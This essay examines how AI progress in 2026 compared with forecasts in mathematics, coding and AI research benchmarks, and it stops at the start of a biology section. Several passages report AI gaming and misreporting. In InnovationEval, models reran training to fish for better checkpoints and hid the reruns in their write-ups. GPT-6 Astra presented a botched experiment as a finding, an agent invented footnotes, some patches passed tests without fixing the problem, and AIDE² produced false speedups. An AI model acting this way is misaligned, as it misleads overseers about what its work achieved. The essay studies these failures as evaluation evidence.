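A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on real research questions that no model could have seen. For the first round, in February 2026, the team's eleven members chose ten *lemmas*, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, from their own unreleased papers. Anyone could use any system to try to prove them within a week.

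Litt had expected AI to solve two or three of the ten problems. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that OpenAI's model seems to have proved five and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Each system solved several problems that the other could not, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight.

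Publicly available models did far worse. The organisers had tried the best of them before posting the problems and got two proofs. During the week, amateurs and professionals linked models together to catch each other's mistakes, which produced one more proof. Howlett says the gap between three and eight could be due to better unreleased models, better internal set-ups, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said that nobody had intervened in its attempts, but the organisers could not check this.

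By Litt's account, the models also produced thousands of pages of rubbish alongside the correct proofs. A model would overstate a published theorem it cited, or make a fatal mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Checking was so hard that the team hired anonymous reviewers for the next round.

The second round was much stricter. Ten researchers from different fields each supplied a question they had solved but not published. The organisers ran every system themselves so that nobody could help it answer, and 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. The organisers accepted only publicly available models, which ruled out Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part.

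Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports the results, released on 10 June. A team from the Swiss university ETH Zurich solved six of the ten problems with a system in which three companies' chatbots checked and improved ChatGPT's answers. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, came second, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own third and a Princeton system fourth. All four systems failed to solve the same three problems.

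The organiser Lauren Williams was not sure that those three were harder. They tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas their proofs needed. On another problem, several systems adapted an existing proof without citing it and copied some phrases line by line. This fits Litt's view that models get much of their strength from what they have read.

Castelvecchi's headline is misleading in one respect. The test included only problems that a mathematician had already solved, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten. No single person had to solve all ten problems, in ten fields, without preparation. In a fair comparison, mathematicians who had not written the questions would have taken the same test, and they might well have scored below six.

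Ten problems are also too few to measure progress precisely. If a system solves six of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 31% to 83%. If it solves three, the interval is about 11% to 60%. Public systems probably did improve between February and June, but the two rounds used different problems and the intervals are wide, so the results don't show by how much.

### The results of 6 October

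OpenAI's release came less than four months after that headline. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model and says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Litt's "small sliver" was a fair description in August. By October the results covered too many subjects for the phrase to fit, but the work was still of one kind, solving problems that people had posed.

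| | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 9% of those posed | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of results | about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of results | about 100 |
| With a complete proof in Lean | 42% of results | about 156 |
| Counterexamples | 21% of results | 78 |

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14, together less than 5% of the total. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

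The last row of the table is relevant to Dan Romik's July forecast that AI's breakthroughs would, for now, mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. Less than three months later, OpenAI had a large collection of results, about four-fifths of which were neither.

One of the longest papers, a 199-page proof by OpenAI's model, should have changed forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how regularly the primes are spread. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and under the hypothesis that real part is always exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in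 a thin region that narrows farther along the strip.

The practical meaning is a bound on how far the number of primes below x can stray from the predicted number:

- OpenAI's result: an error of roughly x^(7/8) at most
- the Riemann hypothesis: roughly x^(1/2) at most

For x = 10¹⁶ these are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the hypothesis remained a million times more precise. But the number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving the weaker statement without also proving the hypothesis.

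People gave the model little guidance on most of the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot see whether the other prompts contained useful hints. The zeta result was an exception to the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing. People also wrote the 4,000 good questions, a contribution that is easy to overlook.

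### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was much larger. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that he used internal Claude models.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. He had the idea of combining two lines of thought that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding real setting. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it proposed how long a central chain of constructions should be, and he expected the answer to astonish other mathematicians. The proof was therefore joint work and would not count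 as the work of an AI "operating independently" under the Metaculus question.

The letter's timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins on 6 October, with one of the ideas in OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November. If that is right, an unreleased model at one company produced a step that helped a mathematician and another company's unreleased model reach the proof within six weeks. A forecaster who treated each result as a separate event would have missed this, because each new theorem gives the next attempt something to build on.

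Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. It still took the Lean community just a day to certify the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
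- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
- The reasoning is valid. Several separately written proof checkers accepted it, two of which come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Forecasters expected a proof much later than it came. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the announcement, Metaculus's expected date for a proof was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. He notes that many users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it about a 40-day window. It put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. According to Alpöge's timeline, the proof was complete four days before he announced it,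 so forecasts made in those four days were about a proof that already existed.

### Which warning came first

| Date | Best FrontierMath score | What people expected | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | Tao: the harder problems will resist AI for several years. A month later, AI researchers' median for a famous open problem is about 2054 | – |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | In November, Metaculus median for an AI solving a Millennium problem alone: June 2035 | Gold standard at the Olympiad in July, on problems for school students |
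| February to June 2026 | 87% in June, after the revision | Litt expects two or three First Proof solutions. Metaculus median in June: December 2035 | First Proof: up to eight of ten across company systems, then six of ten for the best public system |
| October to November 2026 | 94% (September) | Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis, just before the proof: 2035 | 372 results, then the Riemann hypothesis |

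FrontierMath gave the earliest sign. By the end of 2025, nine months before OpenAI's release, someone who expected its steep rise to carry over to open problems could have predicted major results. But the score gave no reason to expect that, because it counts correct answers to questions that mathematicians have already answered. At a score of 40%, original research could have been one year away or twenty. The very low first score had also become seriously misleading a month after launch.

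First Proof's first round came two months after the 40.7% score and was a better guide. The systems wrote proofs, while FrontierMath requires only answers, and nobody had published the statements they were proving. The round also came eight months before OpenAI's release, which is a useful lead time. The case for relying on it is stronger in hindsight than it was then, because in February the organisers could not rule out human help, and in June the news coverage stressed how far AI had to go.

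Experts' reactions to finished work were far better evidence than the dates they predicted, which were the worst evidence in the table. Litt expected two or three solutions from First Proof, saw about eight, and immediately said that capabilities were improving very quickly. He gave up his bet two months before the October release, while forecasters on Metaculus were still predicting a date a decade away. Tao's co-author forecast is the exception among the dates, but it is a single forecast by an unusually well-placed person.

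### Why so few people saw it coming

Todd attributes his low estimate partly to having expected a larger gap between FrontierMath's hard problems, which have known answers, and work that needs new insight. Many people shared that assumption, and Litt's account of what scores measure is the best argument for it.

The gap did not really close, however. GPT-6 Astra had solved only 3% of the Erdős problems within the standard budget, and OpenAI's internal model got results on 9% of the problems in the October release. What people underrated was how much a low success rate can produce when attempts are cheap:

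- 3% of 4,000 problems = 120 results
- 9.3% of 4,000 problems = 372 results

If a model solves 9% of problems, a mathematician who tries it on ten favourites has about a 40% chance of seeing no solutions, and could then reasonably conclude that the model is not ready. A company that tries it on 4,000 problems would expect about 360 solutions. Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of problems, since according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

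Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. It was not picked from a list of 4,000 after the fact, which counts against the suspicion that AI companies just solve whichever problems happen to be easy for a machine.

Machine checking explains part of the speed. In February, experts had to search thousands of pages for errors, but by November a computer could certify 17 million lines within a day. A system that can test its own proofs can discard the bad ones and keep trying. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything a machine can test conclusively. But 58% of the October results had no complete Lean proof, so a model can evidently do a lot of good mathematics without one.

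Lean also certifies only what is written in Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof can be sound while the written argument has a gap, and the written argument is the one other mathematicians want to learn from.

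The third explanation, and probably the most important for the spring and summer of 2026, is that the strongest models were unreleased. In February the companies' unreleased systems had solved up to eight First Proof problems, while publicly available models had solved three. The organisers then reasonably decided to test only public models, which made the experiment cleaner but left out the strongest systems. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the test to include the companies' internal models, to find out where the frontier was.

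Individual experts had the same problem. Xiaolei Wu had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F, an object in algebra. When he learned on 7 October that OpenAI had settled it, he supposed that he had lacked the newest model or enough tokens. His attempts were a proper test on a question he knew well, but they tested a different model from the one that succeeded.

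The secrecy of internal models can explain why forecasts were wrong by months, but not why some were wrong by decades. Public models soon caught up. By mid-October, *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) described a routine in which someone gives Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra a link to an open problem, adds a few words of encouragement and waits an hour or two. Forecasts of 2035 or 2054 were far too late even for public models. The forecasters misjudged the pace of progress, and access to internal models would only have shown them their error sooner.

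### Whether proving theorems is enough

Some mathematicians reply that all this concerns only part of their subject, because the product of mathematics is understanding and theorems are a by-product. Bessis argued this in April 2026 in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quoting the mathematician William Thurston, who said that the product was "clarity and understanding". Bessis wrote before AI had met the old standard, so he cannot be accused of inventing a new one afterward. Litt had taken a similar view in January.

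In June, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026) that the models were weak at knowing why they were doing what they were doing. Mathematicians solve problems as part of a larger research programme, which the models did not have.

The reactions that mathematicians sent to a website in the days after the October release only partly support this reply. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects gut feelings from people who chose to write in, so it cannot show what most mathematicians think, but it does show how specialists responded to results in their own fields.

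Nicholas Williams wrote that, besides solving problems, mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be, and that the goal must always be human understanding. But he added that the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart. Wu found that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field. He had expected this to happen about a year later, a much more accurate forecast than those on Metaculus. He also noticed colleagues claiming that the solved problems in their own areas had not been so important after all.

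Roman Sauer went further, calling two of the solutions "deeply creative". He recognised a favourite technique of his in both, although they solved seemingly unrelated problems. He warned mathematicians against retreating to whatever they currently regard as the human part of the work. Amit Sahai had reached a similar opinion before the release. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) wrote that the systems he had worked with were producing beautiful new ideas and doing much more than quick calculation.

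These observations are direct evidence against the claim that AI only recombines and calculates, but not against the claim that it seldom chooses the questions. People supplied all the problems in the October release, as well as the plan that Alpöge and Claude started from. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to the habit of asking what will happen to mathematics, because he thinks it turns mathematicians into spectators when they could be deciding what they want to happen.

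*Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026), a personal account by a blogger who does mathematics, gives a rough measure of the work that remains. AI can often do in minutes what used to take the blogger hours, yet the blogger estimates an overall productivity gain of only about 50%. With that gain, the same work takes two-thirds of the time. If AI does its share instantly, that share used to take only a third of the blogger's time. The other two-thirds went into tasks such as finding ideas for theorems and reorganising arguments to make them clear. One person's guess is weak evidence, but the calculation shows how AI can be superhuman at one task and still leave most of a job in place.

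Mathematics may be more than proving theorems, but that does not excuse forecast dates that were wrong by ten or thirty years, because the forecasts were about proving theorems. The AI researchers had estimated when AI would solve a famous problem, Litt had bet on papers of *Annals* quality, and the Metaculus users had named a year for the Riemann hypothesis.

AI can now prove theorems that others have posed at a research level, since specialists accept the results as research at or above their own level. There is no comparable evidence that AI can set the direction of a field. Understanding is harder to classify. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that people could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them, and that this is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because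 mathematicians had not asked for the work, a complaint that Aaronson has little patience with. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which the flood of output halts progress even though AI is superhuman at mathematics, but states explicitly that this is a story and not a prediction.

The Riemann proof shows how far human understanding can fall behind a computer check. According to Torres, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the whole proof by computer within a day and has been writing a guide that a person could follow. The second draft of *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proved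 outright. Rubinstein wrote it with the help of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.

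## Coding and AI research: high scores and unfinished work

In mathematics, major results followed high benchmark scores within a year. But when researchers gave AI systems ordinary software and research work, or gave people AI to help with it, the results were usually worse than the scores suggested. This is surprising for programming, where scores ought to be an even better guide than in mathematics, because the best-known benchmark uses problems from real projects and a computer can run the answers.

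### A trial of developers' own work

At the start of 2025 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was already 72%. Between February and June of that year, METR ran an uplift trial to test whether AI helped experienced programmers with their everyday work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

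Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

- S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They also asked the developers and two groups of outside experts to predict it.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
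| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

On a task that took an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it, but they needed 71. Their estimate after the trial is more worrying than their forecast, because they had finished the work, in projects they knew better than almost anyone, and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

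The slowdown was measured in a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers knew them very well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. An earlier trial had found that AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. That task was self-contained and probably resembled many examples in the models' training data. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible reasons they investigated for the slowdown. They did not conclude that AI was useless for other work, or that later models would be no better.

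The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

The reason is that the developers who gained most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

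A few missing tasks of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, that developers hold back one in five, and that AI would cut the time on those by 90%. If AI saves 4% on the rest, the true saving is

- 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 4% = 21%

METR called its data a very weak guide to the size of the speedup and began redesigning the study. The slowdown measured in early 2025 probably no longer holds, but the follow-up could not establish how large the later benefit was. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked people separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. METR considers surveys useful alongside other evidence but flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Developers in the first trial, for example, gave an estimate afterwards that was wrong by 39 percentage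 points.

### Patches that pass the tests

A trial of this kind measures how much AI helps a person, while SWE-bench measures what a model can do alone. Each task gives the model the code of an open-source project and a description of a real problem in it. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to solve the problem, and a program then runs tests on the result. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, also want the code to be readable, fit in with the rest and leave other features working before they *merge* a patch, or make it part of the project.

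To measure the difference, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 patches written by AI, according to The Decoder. LeadDev reports that the researchers mixed in patches written by people, which showed how often the maintainers would reject human work. After adjusting for that rejection rate, METR (2026) found that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

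According to daily.dev's summary, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code and others for breaking unrelated features. Some patches passed the tests without solving the original problem, which the tests were meant to check.

The figure of one half describes models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and has probably changed since. METR also warned against treating it as a basic limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally receives comments and revises the patch. The same study has a weaker finding that matters more for forecasting, which is that the share of patches maintainers would accept may have risen more slowly than the benchmark scores. If so, extending the trend in scores would predict useful AI programming too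 early, and the error would grow with time.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, its version of SWE-bench, but *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) had already recommended replacing it because its problems had increasingly leaked into training data. In May, when Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9%, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) nevertheless called SWE-bench a "reliable proxy" for coding ability. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which made that model.

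Clark's better evidence is that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI. These people have unusually good access to the models and a professional interest in using them, but they are relying on AI for real work. This is compatible with METR's result, because someone who programs through AI can reject a bad patch and ask for another, which nobody did for the models in METR's study.

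### Reviewers can be too strict or too lenient

Human reviewers may hold AI to a higher standard than they hold people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 survey of code reviewers, asked how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI's version than a person's, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The most experienced reviewers showed much the same preference as the least experienced.

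Some of that caution may be justified, because passing the checks does not prove a change is good. But the caution makes ordinary acceptance rates hard to interpret. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of AI patches meant to make software faster and 65% of similar patches by people. Worse code could explain the gap, but so could reviewers' distrust of AI. METR's comparison is more reliable because its maintainers judged AI and human patches in the same blind review.

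The same study of optimisation patches also provides some evidence of lenient review. Projects took a median of 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, to merge the AI patches they merged, compared with more than two and a half hours for patches written by people. Two minutes is very little time to check that a patch has made a program faster.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) checked 30 merged AI patches that were supposed to improve performance. It found that 18 did, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Many of the patches came with new tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch had done anything. A maintainer's approval is better evidence than a test score if the maintainer has examined the work, but approval alone doesn't show that they did.

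### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tried to avoid both problems by testing models on work that its staff do regularly and know how to judge. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

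Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could delegate the task to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong tested newer models in November. The table compares their grades with their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

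| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Average grade by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

The two November models scored about the same on the index, but their grades on the work differed by 17 points. OpenAI's newer model scored about five points higher on the index than its predecessor, which is more than four months of progress at the usual pace, but both received the same average grade. Chance could explain some of this mismatch, since there were so few tasks and only one attempt at each.

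Uneven skills may also explain some of it. In an earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software. Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software score.

No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the tasks, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A model graded at 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it missed may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which Astra presented as an important finding about the models. Someone with enough expertise to notice the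 mistake would have had to redo the experiment.

The headline result also sounds worse than it is, because "none of the tasks" covers only those left after Epoch AI removed one that a model could do. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense in a test meant to track future progress.

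Feedback might have improved the results, though an earlier attempt suggests that it doesn't always help enough. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The model fixed some faults but introduced others, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier. He also asked AI agents to copy a finished article into a newsletter platform, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

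Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each of his three tasks by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. Hong's results in November fit the low odds for 2026, although the tasks were different. Ho's forecasts for writing and publishing articles were not based on a benchmark trend that measured the whole job, and he called his method for the writing task "vibes-based forecasting".

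### Three tests of AI research

Companies most want to know whether AI can do AI research, because a model that could do so might speed up the development of its successors. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests this by asking models to match a discovery that people have already made but the models have not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, whose target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

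GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to devise, build and test a new training method that would beat an existing one, the baseline. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with that of the human method:

- share of the human gain = (model's result − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's result − baseline)

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. In Owen's full report of the same title (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2% of the gain, which is practically no improvement.

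Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. If the runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

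Newer models did better but still did not match SDPO, even though their training data probably included the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Models therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used expert judgment instead of a numerical target. They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most research benchmarks would miss such failures because they cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

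The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested whether models can choose good experiments, a skill that researchers often call research taste and regard as hard to teach. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while one separate coding agent did all the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task, so it needed about 43% as much for the same progress.

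That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At this rate, gaining a 2.3-fold lead takes just over three and a half months, so a model from early summer would only have matched the best human attempts.

### How all of these can be true

The tests used different models, and models now improve a lot in a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which performed poorly on InnovationEval, were older than Opus 5.5. But age can't fully explain the poor results, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 also failed Epoch AI's office tasks in the autumn.

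The tests also covered different parts of research. TasteVal supplied the question and a coding agent that worked reliably enough for the experiments. InnovationEval required the model to have an idea, implement it, interpret the results and report them honestly, and failure at any of these could ruin the project. Economists call this an *O-ring* process, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. These invented figures show the effect:

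| Step | Researcher | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising idea | 50% | 20% |
| Designing the experiment | 70% | 98% |
| Building and running it | 80% | 98% |
| Interpreting the result correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Average over the four steps | 73% | 74% |
| Chance that the whole project succeeds | 25% | 15% |

The AI system has the higher average and is far better at two of the steps, but the researcher is more likely to finish the project. The AI would correctly rank first on a benchmark of experimental design and second on a test of complete projects.

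Repeated attempts could close that gap if they are cheap. With a 15% chance per attempt, five independent attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success. But repetition only helps if someone can recognise the successful attempt. This is much harder in machine learning than in mathematics, where a proof checker can do it. Checking a training method takes expensive runs whose results vary by chance, and in InnovationEval, the models' write-ups made failures look like successes.

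Epoch AI has tried to divide the whole job of research at a leading AI company into tasks, and lists more than sixty in six categories. It rated each one from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI can automate the task. The ratings are expert guesses, but the list makes it easier to notice when a high benchmark score covers only three or four of the tasks.

### What lets a score run ahead of the skill

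Epoch AI says that testing models mainly on tidy tasks is like searching under a streetlight because it is easy to look there. Ordinary work involves missing information, awkward software and colleagues with unstated preferences. Agents that could write complicated programs failed to copy an article from one website to another, although the task is intellectually easy.

Automatic marking widens the gap, because a program checks only what its author thought to include. SWE-bench's tests, for example, could not detect unreadable code. An AI can also optimize for the marking program instead of the task. In November, *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) described AIDE², an AI agent from the start-up Weco that spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The result outperformed a version that human engineers had refined for two years, but the agent also produced some false speedups that satisfied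 the measurement without making anything faster.

Quick feedback especially helps models improve at the skill being tested. A company can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times in training and reward the attempts that pass. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing an important research question, because its importance may take years to become clear, or for writing a good article, because editors disagree about quality. Scores on quickly marked tasks will therefore tend to rise first, and a forecaster who applies their trend to the rest of the job will predict too early that AI can do it.

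The models in these tests also seldom had to choose the research question. Even InnovationEval, the most open-ended test, specified what kind of method to invent and what to improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed practice at AI companies in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November. The primer reports that AI systems now write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

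Some of the research tests probably understate AI's ability. InnovationEval compared the models with a method that was published because it worked. Many competent researchers would fail to invent something as good with 3,000 hours of computing, and Epoch AI did not ask any to try. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors who rejected the papers were judging rival answers to their own questions, and two papers are too few for a general conclusion. Only TasteVal, of the three, gave people the same tasks as the models, so it gives the clearest comparison between AI and researchers, though only for one part of research.

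### The share of code that AI writes

Company leaders often measure progress instead by the share of their code that AI writes. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, the share for September was above 90%.

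On those figures, Amodei's company reached 90% within eighteen months of the forecast, which had allowed at most six. That fits Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb that "six months" from a company leader means six to eighteen. The forecast did not make clear whose code it covered, and reaching 90% across all businesses would have taken longer. It was still closer than many experts' forecasts on other questions about AI, which expected progress to take years longer than it did.

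The share of code that AI writes is evidence that it does useful work outside a benchmark, since engineers would not keep merging code that continually broke their products. But the share measures who wrote the code, which may have little to do with who made the decisions. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of the code changes submitted for review involved little human interaction, so people were still substantially involved in most of them.

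The amount of code written is also a poor measure of progress. According to the same Anthropic filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this doesn't mean research went 45 times as fast. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI can write longer code to do the same thing, or split one piece of work into several.

Even a real speedup in coding has a limited effect on research if the other work takes as long as before. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If coding takes a fraction f of the time and AI makes it s times faster, then

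- overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

For a researcher who spends 40% of the time coding, a tenfold speedup in coding makes the whole job about 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time, the job would still be only about 1.7 times as fast. AI could be writing every line of code, and people would spend all their time choosing questions, waiting for experiments and working out what the results meant.

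OpenAI has instead set targets based on research jobs. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that in September the company announced it had built an "automated research intern" on schedule, and that it plans a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets are closer to research-level skill than a share of code is, but OpenAI both chose the job description and judged that its system had met it.

Clark's case for automated research relies heavily on coding. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he wrote that he was very confident of further huge improvements in engineering, but that there was little evidence of AI producing the rare insights that change a whole field. He added that even if AI improved only at engineering, companies that used it could still work much faster and need less labour.

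## Biology: experts who were too slow on the test and too fast on the laboratory

Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute allow a direct comparison between expert forecasts of AI's test scores and of its practical results in biology. In the first, experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test. In the second, experts expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did. The panels differed, so the same people did not necessarily make both mistakes.

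### A test of advice on failed experiments

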